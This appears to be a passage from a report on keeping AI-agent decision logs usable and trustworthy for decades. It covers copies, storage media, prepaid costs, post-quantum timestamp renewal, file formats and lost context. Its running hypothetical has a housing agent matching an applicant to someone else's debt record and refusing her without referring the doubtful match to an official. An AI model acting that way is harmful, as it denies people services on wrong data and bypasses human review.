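| Arrangement | Chance of losing everything in 30 years |
|---|---|
| One copy | 45% |
| Three independent copies, never repaired | 9% |
| Three independent copies, repaired every five years | 0.5% |
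| Three independent copies, repaired every year | 0.02% |
| Four independent copies, repaired every year | 0.0005% |
| Three copies, repaired every year, with the shared cause | 3% |
| Four copies, repaired every year, with the shared cause | 3% |

A fourth copy hardly reduces the risk if a single cause can destroy all the copies. Cutting the chance of such a loss to 0.01 per cent a year would bring the total risk down to about 0.3 per cent. The agency would therefore reduce its risk far more by moving one of its three copies out of reach of whatever threatens the other two than by buying another disk for the same building.

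The 0.1 per cent is an assumption, and nobody can measure such a rate for one archive. But shared causes of failure do exist. TechRadar reports that one of Backblaze's Toshiba drive models failed at a yearly rate of 16.95 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and 4.14 per cent in the next quarter, as the company installed a software fix. If an agency had stored all three copies on that model and the higher rate had lasted a year, the chance of losing all three would have been about 0.5 per cent, roughly 600 times the chance at a yearly failure rate of 2 per cent.

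In early 2026 Backblaze traced problems in another drive model to two mechanical faults, one that affected writing and one that appeared when drives lost power and restarted. For a long time the failure rate looked acceptable. Staff reduced the restarts and stopped sending new data to the affected groups of drives while they investigated. An agency with three disks would have had too few failures to see a pattern, so it should buy different models from different makers.

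Besides a model of disk, the three copies may share an administrator who holds all the passwords, or a budget that pays for them all. LOCKSS spreads its copies over many institutions, but a bug in the software they all run could still harm every copy. The five custodians who share the key could also hold the files, as long as they don't use the same cloud provider.

An offline copy removes one important shared cause of data loss. Network World's *AI data boom gives tape storage a new lease on life* (2026) describes the gap between a stored tape and any network as protection that no hacker can get around, which is true only while the tape is on the shelf. An attacker who controls the backup software can write garbage to the next tape, and a thief can take one. A custodian also has to load a tape to check it, which is best done on a separate machine that can't write to it, and never with every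 copy loaded at once.

### Tape, glass, DNA and ceramics

Three newer media are meant to last for centuries without recopying. Microsoft's Project Silica uses very short laser pulses to make tiny marks inside glass, and a microscope reads them. DNA storage encodes the data in the order of the four chemical units that make up synthetic DNA. Ceramic storage uses a laser to mark a thin, hard layer.

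| Medium | Evidence on lifetime | Writing speed | Availability in 2026 | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk | Observed in large fleets, but mostly for less than ten years | About 250 to 290 MB a second | On sale, but scarce | Any ordinary computer |
| LTO-10 tape | Maker's rating of up to 30 years | 440 MB a second | On sale | LTO-10 drive |
| Glass | Estimates from heating tests | Much slower than tape for each laser beam | Research system | Special microscope and decoding software |
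| DNA | Estimates from heating tests, and ancient DNA that survived in the cold | Very slow and expensive | Specialist use | DNA sequencer and decoding software |
| Ceramic | Estimates from heating tests | Known mainly from prototypes | Early systems | Special optical reader |

Only the disk figures come from watching large numbers of devices until they failed. Fujifilm's 30-year rating for its tape can't be an observed lifetime, because LTO-10 dates from 2025 and even the first LTO tapes are only 26 years old.

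To estimate the lifetime of a long-lived storage medium, engineers heat samples, measure how quickly they degrade and calculate how slowly the same process would run at room temperature. Suppose degradation doubles in speed with every 10 °C rise. A month at 80 °C is then equivalent to 2^6, or 64, months at 20 °C. If the true factor is 1.5 instead of 2, the same month is equivalent to only about 11, so this modest error makes the estimate more than five times too long. The estimate is also valid only if heat speeds up whatever will eventually destroy the sample, and it doesn't cover accidents such as a flood or a dropped box.

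Even so, glass is probably very durable, and nobody can overwrite its marks, which protects the archive from careless administrators and ransom attacks. The agency would have to encrypt each case before writing it, because destroying the key would be the only way to erase one applicant's case from a piece of glass that holds thousands. Reading the glass is the bigger worry, because in 2050 the agency might have flawless glass and no working microscope. It would need to have kept the decoding software and the plans for the microscope on some other medium.

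Tape is more practical than disk for a second or third copy of an archive too large for a few disks. A 40-terabyte cartridge takes about 25 hours to fill or read, so a custodian with a hundred cartridges and one drive needs more than three months to check them all each year. Disks are simpler for the housing agency, which would otherwise have to buy and maintain a tape drive to store 0.3 terabytes, less than 1 per cent of one cartridge.

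### Thirty years paid in advance

A budget cut can't stop the maintenance if the agency pays for all of it at the start. Assume that storing one terabyte costs $10 in the first year, that the agency pays at the beginning of each year, and that the money set aside earns 2 per cent interest. If storage costs fall by 10 per cent a year, each payment needs 0.9 / 1.02, or about 0.88, times as much money today as the one before. The total is

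10 × (1 + 0.88 + 0.88² + … + 0.88²⁹) ≈ $83,

with the unrounded ratio. If costs don't fall, the ratio is 1 / 1.02, and the total is about $228.

If an agency set aside $83 in 2035 and costs then stayed flat, the money would run out after about nine years, in 2044, six years before the reviewer arrived. It would have covered less than a third of the years the agency promised.

Disk prices rose in 2026, by an amount that depended on the buyer. *Computer und Spielekonsolen im Oktober 2026 deutlich teurer als ein Jahr zuvor* (2026), a release from the German statistics office, Destatis, puts the increase for consumers at 40.8 per cent over a year and lists demand from AI data centres as one reason storage became more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* (2026) reports a much steeper rise for a 30-terabyte disk, from $495 ($16.50 a terabyte) in the third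 quarter of 2025 to $1,216 (about $40.50 a terabyte) in August 2026. These prices come from VDURA, which sells storage systems and has already revised its price index once.

The largest customers paid far less. *Seagate HAMRing customers* (Mellor, 2026) reports that Seagate's revenue in its latest quarter was 47.3 per cent higher than a year earlier, while the capacity it shipped grew by 34 per cent. Revenue per terabyte therefore rose by only about 10 per cent, to roughly $16.50. Cloud companies buy most of these disks under long contracts. Seagate and Western Digital have both told investors that their data-centre disks are sold out through 2027, so a small archive has to buy what is left at whatever price it can get.

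If disks cost $40.50 a terabyte and were replaced every five years, the hardware alone would account for about $8 of the $10 yearly cost in the example. At $16.50 a terabyte, it would account for a little over $3. If the whole yearly cost rose by 40 per cent after the first year and then fell by 10 per cent a year as planned, the agency would need about $124 instead of $83.

One bad year doesn't prove that the long decline in storage prices is over. According to Tom's Hardware, the largest disks hold about 585 times as much as they did in 2000, having grown by an average of 29 per cent a year. But prices may not fall if demand grows faster than capacity, and the companies behind LTO have deliberately slowed their plans for larger tapes. A custodian planning in 2035 would do better to set aside the sum that assumes flat costs, and return any surplus, than to rely on a fall in prices.

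The difference is trivial for the housing agency. Three copies of its archive total about one terabyte, so even the higher sum is less than a few days' pay for the person who runs the checks. That person's salary is the expense the agency has to secure. A provider that stores three copies of 1,500 terabytes would need about $370,000 if costs fall and just over $1 million if they don't, and it would need that sum again for each new year of records.

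## Renewing the cryptographic proof as algorithms age

Even if every copy of case 0412 reaches 2050 unchanged, the reviewer may be unable to show that the copies date from 2035. Suppose that on the evening of 14 March 2035 a timestamping authority dates and signs the root of the day's log for the housing agency. In 2050 the reviewer checks the signature with the authority's public key, a published number that matches its secret key. The check is convincing only if nobody else could have made the signature.

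If the timestamping authority's secret key has leaked by 2050, whoever has it can sign a doctored log and date it 14 March 2035, because the signer fills in the date. The certificate that ties the public key to the authority will also have expired. That doesn't make the timestamp false, but the reviewer may have nobody to ask whether the authority ever reported its key stolen. Jerman Blazic, Saljic and Gondrom (2011) point out in *Extensible Markup Language Evidence Record Syntax (XMLERS)* that the authority may have gone out of business. The agency should therefore store the certificate and the list of withdrawn certificates with the timestamp in 2035.

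### Broken signatures and broken hashes

Most of today's signatures rely on calculations that are easy in one direction and infeasible in the other. With RSA, a common signature method, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but no ordinary computer can recover them from the product. A large enough quantum computer could recover the primes and, from them, the secret key. Its owner could then do everything a key thief can, against every authority that uses RSA. A forged timestamp would pass the reviewer's check just as the genuine one from 2035 does.

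A broken hash function lets a forger find two files with the same hash, though it doesn't give anyone a key. The danger depends on whether the forger can choose both files. An applicant could prepare two payslips with the same hash, called a collision, then submit the one that shows 31,000 and in 2050 produce the one that shows 21,000. She has to prepare both before the agency seals the log. The official who wants to change the date of birth in 2041 has a harder task, because the agency sealed the original file six years earlier. He has to find a different file with the same hash as the original, called a second preimage.

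Collisions in a hash function come before second preimages, and in the past they came after years of warning. MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s, lost much of its credibility in 1996, when Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its core component. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published collisions for the whole function in 2004. The following year, they described an attack on MD5's successor, SHA-1, that was faster than guessing but still needed too much computation to carry out. Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a second preimage for either function.

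Quantum computers threaten hash functions much less than they threaten signatures. The best known quantum method for finding a file with a given 256-bit hash cuts the work from about 2^256 attempts to about 2^128, which is still out of reach. The US standards institute NIST believes that its approved symmetric methods with 128 bits of security today meet at least the lowest of its five post-quantum security levels, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Symmetric methods don't use a public key, and cryptographers usually class hash functions with them. SHA-256 offers 128 bits of security even against collisions.

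A root printed in a newspaper has no signature to forge, so it faces less quantum risk than one in a signed timestamp. Public logs and independent co-signers depend on signatures. A blockchain links its blocks with hashes, but its participants also use signatures to agree on new blocks. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has listed those signatures among Ethereum's weak points, and the network has a target of becoming quantum-resistant by December 2029, according to CoinGape's *Bitcoin and Ethereum Face New Regulatory Clock After EU Flags Post-Quantum Migration* (2026).

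### How soon signatures may fail

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break existing cryptography have fallen steeply. Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration* reports that in 2021, breaking RSA with 2,048-bit keys seemed to require 20 million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer). It gives two estimates from March 2026: under 500,000 from Google and roughly 10,000 for a machine built from neutral atoms.

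These figures overstate the fall if CoinGape is right that Google's estimate is for 256-bit elliptic curves, the basis of another common signature method. CoinGape reports a roughly 20-fold improvement for those curves. Both outlets write mainly about cryptocurrency, and Crypto Valley Journal misnumbers the executive order it describes, so their figures may be unreliable. Today's chips have around 1,000 physical qubits. Even the lowest estimate requires ten times as many, all working together reliably through a long computation.

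Forecasts of when such a machine will exist differ by several years. Microsoft and other companies have warned that it could arrive within five years, according to Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*. Microsoft builds quantum computers, so it has some incentive to predict an early date. *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*, published by MeriTalk, reports that the US Office of Management and Budget expects current encryption could become vulnerable within the next decade. Either forecast should concern an agency whose signatures must still be credible in 2050.

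Governments have set dates for replacing the vulnerable methods:

| Authority | What has to change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Methods for agreeing on secret keys, in the most important federal systems | End of 2030 |
| United States | Digital signatures in the same systems | End of 2031 |
| NIST | Vulnerable methods allowed only at the user's own risk | After 2030 |
| NIST | Vulnerable methods prohibited | After 2035 |
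| European Union | Member states start the transition | End of 2026 |
| European Union | High-risk uses | End of 2030 |
| European Union | As many other systems as practically feasible | 2035 |
| United Kingdom | Priority systems | 1 January 2031 |
| United Kingdom | All systems | 2035 |

The first two dates come from the White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). NIST's dates come from the timetable accompanying Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026). The European dates are less firm, because the European Commission describes the roadmap behind them as a set of recommendations. Da Pieve's (2026) slides on the roadmap give 2035 as the end date for every risk level, but the roadmap recommends only as much as is feasible, according to Reuters' *Italy working to meet year-end deadline for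 quantum-safe migration strategy, sources say* (2026).

The American order puts secret keys before signatures because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer exists. The housing agency has to consider this when it sends the five custodians their shares of the archive's key, since someone who recorded three shares could later open everything. A later date makes sense for signatures in live systems, because a forger can't do any harm until a quantum computer exists. An archive has less room for delay, because people will still rely on its signatures long after such a computer may have arrived.

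The refusal on 14 March 2035 falls in the last year that NIST's timetable allows the old signatures. NIST notes that earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). At that pace, a transition that began in August 2024, when NIST published its first post-quantum standards, would end between 2034 and 2044. The agency therefore can't assume that its timestamping authority will have switched to post-quantum signatures by 2035, and has to ask the authority about its plans.

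The new signatures are larger, but this hardly affects an archive. Regenscheid (2026) lists 384 bytes for an RSA-3072 signature and 2,420 bytes for one using ML-DSA-44, a post-quantum method. One timestamp a day would take up less than a megabyte a year.

A bigger concern is that post-quantum methods are new. In 2022, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*, two researchers in Belgium took 62 minutes to break SIKE, a post-quantum candidate for agreeing on keys. SIKE never became a standard, and the methods that did had survived years of attacks by then.

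In December 2026 the US National Security Agency called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate one, Reuters reports. The details are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries affect signatures, hash functions or both. Germany's cybersecurity agency sees no immediate, general danger to current standards but doesn't rule out much shorter deadlines, according to Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*. An archive that plans only for quantum computers could therefore be unprepared for a mathematical advance that also weakens its hashes.

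### Evidence records

An archive can keep an old proof valid by having it timestamped again while it is still sound. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, RFC 4998 (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), defines the standard format for this. An evidence record is a chain of timestamps. The first covers the root of the day's Merkle tree, and each later one covers the timestamp before it. The standard describes two kinds of renewal.

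Timestamp renewal is the quick method because nobody has to open the stored records. The custodian hashes the old timestamp and has an authority timestamp the result. This is enough when the old signature method is about to weaken or the authority's certificate is about to expire. By March 2042 the housing agency would have about 2,555 daily timestamps, which it could put into one tree and renew with a single new timestamp.

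But this renewal doesn't change the original tree, so case 0412 is still connected to its root only by SHA-256. If SHA-256 fails, the agency can prove that the root is old but not which records belong under it.

Before that happens, the custodian has to carry out a hash-tree renewal:

1. Choose a new hash function, H, that is still secure.
2. Read the stored record, d, and compute H(d).
3. Collect all the earlier timestamps and Merkle proofs for that record, E, and compute H(E).
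4. Put the two results together and hash them again, which gives H(H(d) + H(E)), where the plus sign means "followed by".
5. Build a new tree from these values for all the records, and have its root timestamped.

The fourth step preserves the proof of the old date because the combined value ties the record to the old evidence at a time when SHA-256 could still show that they matched. A new timestamp on the record alone would prove only that the record existed in 2048, and one on the old evidence alone would still depend on SHA-256 to connect that evidence to the record.

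### From 2035 to 2050

In this example, the agency renews its evidence twice.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2035 | An authority signs the day's root with RSA, which produces timestamp T1 |
| 2042 | An authority signs the hash of T1 with a post-quantum method, which produces T2 |
| 2044 | A quantum computer can forge RSA signatures |
| 2048 | The custodian hashes every record again, together with T1 and T2, using a new function, and obtains T3 |
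| 2049 | Researchers break SHA-256 |
| 2050 | The reviewer verifies the record |

The reviewer works backwards from the newest timestamp.

1. T3's signature is valid, and nobody in 2050 can forge it.
2. The new tree contains the combined value for case 0412, so the record, T1 and T2 all existed in 2048.
3. T2's signature method and SHA-256 were both still secure in 2048, so T2 is genuine, and T1 existed in 2042.
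4. Nobody could forge RSA signatures in 2042, so T1 is genuine, and the record existed on 14 March 2035.

By the time of the review, RSA has been insecure for six years and SHA-256 for one. The proof still holds because a newer timestamp covered the older evidence before each algorithm failed. As Gondrom and colleagues note, the custodian has to monitor only the latest timestamp.

The argument holds only if every method stayed secure until the next timestamp covered it and each authority gave the true date. The reviewer also has to know when each method failed, which may by then require historical research. An evidence record can include a list of when each method was considered secure. Under the 2007 standard, no timestamp protects that list, so a forger could change it. Jerman Blazic and colleagues recommend storing the list that applied at each renewal in a part of the record that the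 timestamps cover.

### A renewal that comes too late

Now suppose that the agency forgets the renewal in 2042 and makes up for it in 2045, a year after RSA has failed.

In 2044 an official with access to a quantum computer works out the authority's secret key from its public key. He corrects the date of birth in the stored query, recomputes the log and signs the new root with the date 14 March 2035. In 2045 the agency submits this forged timestamp for renewal, an honest authority signs its hash, and the 2048 renewal proceeds as planned.

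The reviewer in 2050 finds that every hash matches and every signature passes, but the evidence record fails because its second timestamp came too late. The standard requires each timestamp to be valid at the time of the one that follows. The first timestamp relies on RSA, and the second was made in 2045, when forging RSA signatures was already possible.

It would also fail if the official had never touched the file. The genuine timestamp and the forged one look alike in 2045, and a new signature on either proves only that it existed in 2045. No later renewal can prove what existed before 2044, because nobody recorded it in time. The reviewer can't date the record any earlier than 2045, four years after the applicant's complaint gave the agency a motive to change it.

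The late renewal still exposes any change made after 2045. The agency may also have evidence that never depended on RSA, such as a root printed in a newspaper in 2035, which the forged log wouldn't match.

The consequences of missing the deadline for a hash function are less clear-cut. Suppose that by 2048 researchers can find collisions for SHA-256 but not second preimages. Under the standard, a renewal made after that point is invalid. A court might reasonably accept it anyway, because nobody could have prepared two files with the same hash in 2035, when finding collisions was not yet feasible. This argument fails once second preimages can be found, and hashing the archive again would then only show what it contained that day.

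The people keeping a record may not learn in time that a method has failed, because whoever breaks it first may keep quiet. Gondrom and colleagues therefore recommend at least two evidence records for the same data, using different hash functions and authorities with different signature methods. If each of three timestamps in a record has a 2 per cent chance of failing secretly before the next one covers it, the record has about a 6 per cent chance of failing. Two such records that fail independently have about a 0.3 per cent chance of both failing. A second authority would add very little protection against a quantum computer if both authorities used RSA.

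### Reading the whole archive again

Hash-tree renewal is awkward for archives that keep their records offline. The custodian can't compute a new hash from an old one, so someone has to fetch every tape and read it in full before the old hash function fails. If renewal fell due in 2048, an archive on glass that nobody planned to open until 2050 would need a working microscope two years early.

The housing agency can read its 0.3 terabytes from a disk in about 20 minutes. A provider that stores 1,500 terabytes a year would have 22,500 after fifteen years, or about 560 of the largest LTO-10 tapes. At 25 hours a tape, ten drives running continuously would need about two months to read them. The eight years of warning for MD5 and twelve for SHA-1 would be ample for this. But two cases are too few to reliably predict how much warning there will be for the next function, so a custodian that needs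 years to find money and drives should start at the first serious warning.

An agency can avoid the rush by hashing each record in 2035 with two unrelated functions, such as SHA-256 and SHA3-256, and keeping a separate evidence record for each function. If one function fails, the other protects the archive until the next yearly check for damage, when the custodian can add a replacement. The second set of hashes would take up about 3 megabytes of the housing agency's storage a year.

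Encryption complicates renewal because the proof for an encrypted file covers only the encrypted bytes. If the custodians re-encrypt the file with a stronger method, the bytes change and no longer match the proof. With some kinds of encryption, a forger can also choose a different key that turns the same bytes into a different text. In 2035, the agency should choose a method that rules this out. Otherwise, the custodians may have to decrypt all 150,000 cases in 2048 to renew the proof of their contents.

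Records that the agency has deleted can't go through this renewal. Suppose the agency kept only the hash of the applicant's refusal letter, and she kept the letter itself. She can prove that her copy is genuine as long as SHA-256 remains secure. The custodian can seal the old hash again in 2048, but it can't compute a new one for a letter it no longer has. Once someone can make second preimages, invented letters could also match the old hash. The applicant can protect herself by having her copy timestamped with a newer hash function before then, but she would have to know that her proof was about to expire.

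## Reading an old record: file formats and missing context

The reviewer in 2050 may have an intact copy of case 0412, with sound proof of its date, and still be unable to use it. Even if a program can still open the file, the record may list the applicant's income as 31,000 without giving the currency or saying whether that is per year or per month. Staff at the housing agency left these details out in 2035 because they all knew them.

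### Whether file formats die

The computer scientist Jeff Rothenberg published the best-known warning about unreadable files in *Scientific American* in 1995. In an expanded version, *Ensuring the Longevity of Digital Information* (1999), he imagines his grandchildren finding a CD-ROM in his attic in 2045, and a letter that describes the disc as the key to his fortune. They can read the letter at once, but to read the disc they need a working drive and software that can interpret the bits.

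Nobody can work out how to read a file's bits from the bits alone. Suppose a file begins 01111. Its author meant the first four bits, 0111, as the number 7, to show that each character after them takes up seven bits. A reader who takes the first five bits instead gets 15 and divides the rest of the file into characters in the wrong places. Adding another number to give the length of the first doesn't solve the problem, because the reader then has to know the length of the added number. Some of the explanation therefore has to be readable without a machine, like a letter on paper.

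Rothenberg admits that there were few well-documented cases of outright data loss. The tapes of the 1960 US census became obsolete faster than expected, but staff copied most of the data, and the original returns survived on microfilm. He suspects that people rescue the data they already know is important and don't notice when other data is lost. The record of an autonomous system's routine refusal could be lost this way, because few people would think it important enough to rescue.

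David Rosenthal, who founded the LOCKSS library system with Vicky Reich, replies that the web has made this warning largely out of date. Each format that worried Rothenberg belonged to a single program, and the program's maker could change the format quickly. Many independent programs read web formats such as HTML and PDF, and Reich and Rosenthal argue in *Cliff Lynch's festschrift* (2025) that a change that made old files unreadable would split the web into parts that couldn't communicate.

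In *The Half-Life of Digital Formats* (2010), Rosenthal roughly estimated how long file formats last. He assumed that 100 formats were widely used, and he had seen none of them die in 15 years. If their half-life were 100 years, about seven should have died in that time (nearer ten, if formats are equally likely to die at any age), so he concluded that the half-life is probably longer.

The estimate depends on what counts as a dead format. A reader of Rosenthal's blog objected that Word 97 had misplaced parts of Word 95 documents, so that some text covered other text. Rosenthal answered that he meant formats that were "no longer practically accessible", and these documents were still accessible. A court would want a stricter test, since the covered text might contain the reason for a refusal.

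An office may also be unable to read a format that is still readable elsewhere. Rosenthal discusses a patient in Worcester who asked to see an eight-year-old heart scan and learned that recovering it would cost a couple of thousand pounds, because the hospital's computers could no longer read the format. The patient couldn't see his scan, though Rosenthal thinks the case is less simple than it looks.

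### Stable files, unstable field names

Agent logs commonly use JSON, a plain-text format that puts a name before each value. Rosenthal's argument almost certainly covers JSON because so many programs on the web use it, and people can read it without special software anyway. Rothenberg's worry applies better to the names, which somebody has to choose. Rosenthal himself holds, in *Format obsolescence* (2010), that the formats that do become obsolete are the rare ones, and a set of field names that one company invented for its own logs is very rare.

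OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains a shared set of names for the data that software reports about itself, including one for generative AI. Some of the changes to it appear in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*:

| Old field | Content | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.prompt` | Full text sent to the model | Removed, with no direct replacement |
| `gen_ai.completion` | Full text of the model's answer | Removed, with no direct replacement |
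| `gen_ai.system` | Company or product behind the model | Renamed `gen_ai.provider.name` |
| `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` | Number of tokens sent to the model | Renamed `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` |
| `gen_ai.usage.completion_tokens` | Number of tokens in the answer | Renamed `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |

OpenTelemetry's version 1.27, from 2024, still included both full-text fields. Newer versions put the conversation into structured lists of messages. The project has since moved all its AI fields to a separate repository, so the address of the documentation has changed too.

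OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says existing tools should keep using the old names by default and offer the new ones as an option. This protects companies from sudden breakage, but two logs from the same week can use different names for the same thing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, describes further variations. Some tools replace the standard names with their own. Others use the right names but store numbers as text, and companies' own logging code may use names based on internal jargon.

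Groves warns that a mismatched name produces zeros on a dashboard and no error message. Suppose that in 2037 the housing agency renames the field that records referrals to an official. A reviewer who searches for the new name finds no referrals in 2035 or 2036 and may conclude that the agent never asked for help in those years.

Records that follow the convention can also lack important material. According to the database company Greptime (2026), a popular tool for logging calls to OpenAI's models captures prompts and answers only if somebody turns this on. OpenTelemetry recommends recording at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document an agent retrieves. For the landlord's reference, these might be "doc_123" and 0.95. If only these were recorded and nobody kept the document, the reviewer can't read what the agent retrieved.

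The agency could prevent most of this in 2035 by storing the version number and full text of its naming convention with the logs, along with a list of its own additions. Rosenthal advises archives to wait until a format becomes obsolete, because at 3 per cent real interest, five cents invested today would pay for a one-dollar repair in 100 years. His advice is sound for software that thousands of others will also keep, but not for the agency's own list of field names, because there may be no copy to buy in 2050.

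### Migration, emulation and the BBC's Domesday discs

Archivists have two ways to open a file whose original program no longer runs. They can convert the file to a newer format, which is called migration, or imitate the old computer in software so that the original program runs on a new machine, which is called emulation. Between 2001 and 2003, separate teams tried both on the BBC's Domesday Project.

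The BBC published its Domesday Project, a portrait of Britain, in 1986, 900 years after William the Conqueror's survey. About a million people contributed, including children at 10,000 schools, according to Innovations Report's *CAMiLEON*. The BBC put their texts, photographs and maps on two videodiscs, which needed a special player attached to a school microcomputer. The whole package cost around £4,000, so few schools bought it. By 2002 some players still worked but had become fragile.

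Ariadne's *Domesday Redux* recounts the migration through three people who took part. One of them, Adrian Pearce, had a working system but no technical documentation. He connected it to a PC and began copying the data, which took more than 50 hours for some files. Then the old computer's main circuit board failed, and he had to find another. He worked out the structure of over 300 megabytes by studying the raw codes, "like an enormous hexadecimal crossword". One puzzle was that the same map reference could mean one place in Britain and another in Ireland. Producing a Windows version took sixteen months.

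The CAMiLEON research project built an emulator instead. Andy Finney, who had produced the original discs, wanted to take the images from the master tapes, which had turned up in a colleague's loft and were visibly better than the discs. The CAMiLEON team thought the discs' faults were part of the original experience. Sharper pictures are an improvement for a library visitor, but a reviewer who wants to know what an official could see on a screen in 2035 needs the faults preserved.

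A converted file no longer matches its hash from 2035, and repeated conversions can add errors. The reader who objected to Rosenthal's claim about Word also recalled Macintosh drawings that turned into garbage after three conversions.

Emulation leaves the file unchanged, but the emulator also needs maintenance. Flash, once a common format for web animations and games, lost official support at the end of 2020. Scott (2020), in *Flash Animations Live Forever at the Internet Archive*, announced that an emulator called Ruffle would play many Flash animations and games, though not with full compatibility. Rosenthal (2020), in *I Rest My Case*, argued that this showed even a dead web format can stay accessible.

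*The Irony of Preservation* (2026) describes a less comfortable experience at a lab that preserves digital literature. The lab had used another system, Conifer, for Flash works that Ruffle handled badly, but in December 2025 Conifer's owner announced that it was winding the system down. At first only 85 of 282 works could move to Ruffle. By May 2026 the lab had converted all 680 of its Flash works, but it had paused full testing to do so, and some may not behave as they should.

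For its text logs, the housing agency only needs to keep the originals and convert copies for convenience. Emulation is more useful for the case-handling program that officials used. Running the archived model again is a separate, harder problem. Whichever method the agency chooses, it should check the result while the old system still works. The Domesday rescuers call a working original "invaluable" for this check, and they warn against using their project as a model for routine preservation.

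### Knowledge that future readers will lack

Pearce could make up for the missing documentation with sixteen months of work because the discs contained enough clues, but a reviewer can't work out what "reason code 17" meant that way. Archivists have a standard for this problem, the reference model for an open archival information system (OAIS). Space agencies began developing it in the 1990s because they expected old mission data to become unusable. The current, third edition is ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025). "Open" refers to how the standard was developed, as Dublin Core points out, and doesn't mean that the archive is open to everyone.

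An OAIS archive accepts responsibility for keeping information usable by a "designated community", the readers it expects to serve. It must therefore keep the data together with representation information, which is whatever those readers need to understand the data. Representation information may itself need explaining. To understand code 17, for example, a reader needs the agency's list of codes, which defines it as "rent arrears in the past five years". The allocation rules define arrears, and housing law defines some of the terms in those rules. The archive doesn't have to explain what its readers already know, so an archive for housing lawyers needs fewer explanations than one for the public.

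Readers' knowledge changes, and the archive has to update its explanations to match. In 2035 a note that incomes are yearly, before tax and in the national currency would look pedantic. If the country changes its currency in 2043, somebody should add the note while people still remember the old currency. The model also requires the archive to document where the data came from, how it relates to other records, who may see it and whether anyone has altered it. But a custodian can't use the model to predict which everyday facts will seem strange in 2050.

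### Removing context from the housing entry

Suppose the screening company's reply in case 0412 also included a "risk score" of 4 for the applicant, and the agent wrote her date of birth in its query as 03/05/1998 instead of spelling out the month. The table shows what happens if one piece of context is lost and everything else survives.

| What is missing | What the reviewer still has | What the reviewer can't settle |
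|---|---|---|
| Allocation rules of 1 February 2035 | Arrears of 1,900 and a refusal | Whether a debt of that size justified a refusal |
| The agent's instructions | A doubtful match that the agent didn't refer to an official | Whether the agent ignored the agency's wishes or carried them out |
| The scale of the risk score | A score of 4 | Whether the score counted for or against the applicant |
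| Documentation of the screening database | A query with the date 03/05/1998 | Whether anyone made a mistake, and who |
| Staff custom | "Human approval: none" | Whether an official would have decided differently |

If the rules ignored debts below 2,000, the refusal was wrong even if the debt had been hers. If they didn't, whether the refusal was wrong depends on whose debt it was. Without the rules, the reviewer can still discover that the agent used somebody else's record, but can't tell whether a correct match would have led to the same letter.

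The agent's instructions counted every open case against it, which mainly affects who is to blame. A reviewer who doesn't know about the instructions might blame the supplier for a careless product when the agency had encouraged the carelessness.

A reader can't tell whether a score of 4 is good or bad without knowing whether 5 stands for the riskiest tenants or the most reliable. AI logs can have the same ambiguity. OpenTelemetry notes that a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another, and recommends documenting the possible labels. The reader also needs to know how often tenants with a given score later fell behind with the rent. Refusing a tenant for a score of 4 looks harsh if 6 per cent of tenants with that score fell behind, but is easier to defend if 60 per cent did.

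A missing manual can hide a mistake in the date. To a British reader, 03/05/1998 is 3 May, which matches the application form. If the database read the month first, it searched for someone born on 5 March. The reviewer needs the manual to see that the agent should have written 05/03/1998. If the manual is missing, the query looks correct, and the reviewer may conclude that the applicant really was in debt. OpenTelemetry's convention makes such a gap more likely because, to save space, it advises against logging the optional parts of a tool's definition by default.

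Staff customs are the easiest context to lose because they may never have been written down. Suppose officials all knew that the screening company mixed people up, so they phoned applicants whenever a match looked doubtful, though no rule required it. A reviewer who has only the rules would find that the agent did everything required of an official, but would miss that almost any official would also have phoned the applicant.

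### Fogbank

The United States lost working knowledge of this kind about its own nuclear weapons. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a Trident missile warhead. When the National Nuclear Security Administration needed more of it in the 2000s to refurbish old warheads, it couldn't make any. The agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, quoted in The Herald. The old production plant had been demolished in the 1990s. The auditors put the resulting cost overrun at $69 million.

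Complete records might not have been enough. According to a 2009 article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, cited in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the finished material needed. Modern purification removed it. The people who made the first batches hadn't known the impurity was important, so they couldn't have written that down.

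It is debatable how much the episode proves. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the audit shows bad management but doesn't show that the country lacked the expertise. In answers the Center published, the nuclear agency said that it had solved the problem and that the new material was at least as good as the old. The knowledge was therefore recoverable, but only because engineers could make new batches and test them until they had the right properties. What the staff of a housing office did by habit in 2035 can't be recovered this way, because nobody can run that office again.

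The agency has to capture those habits while people still have them. It could ask several officials to decide the same twenty old cases, record how they do it and keep the recordings with the rules. One reason to prefer this to a questionnaire is that people may not know which of their habits matter.

### Reasoning text that people can't follow

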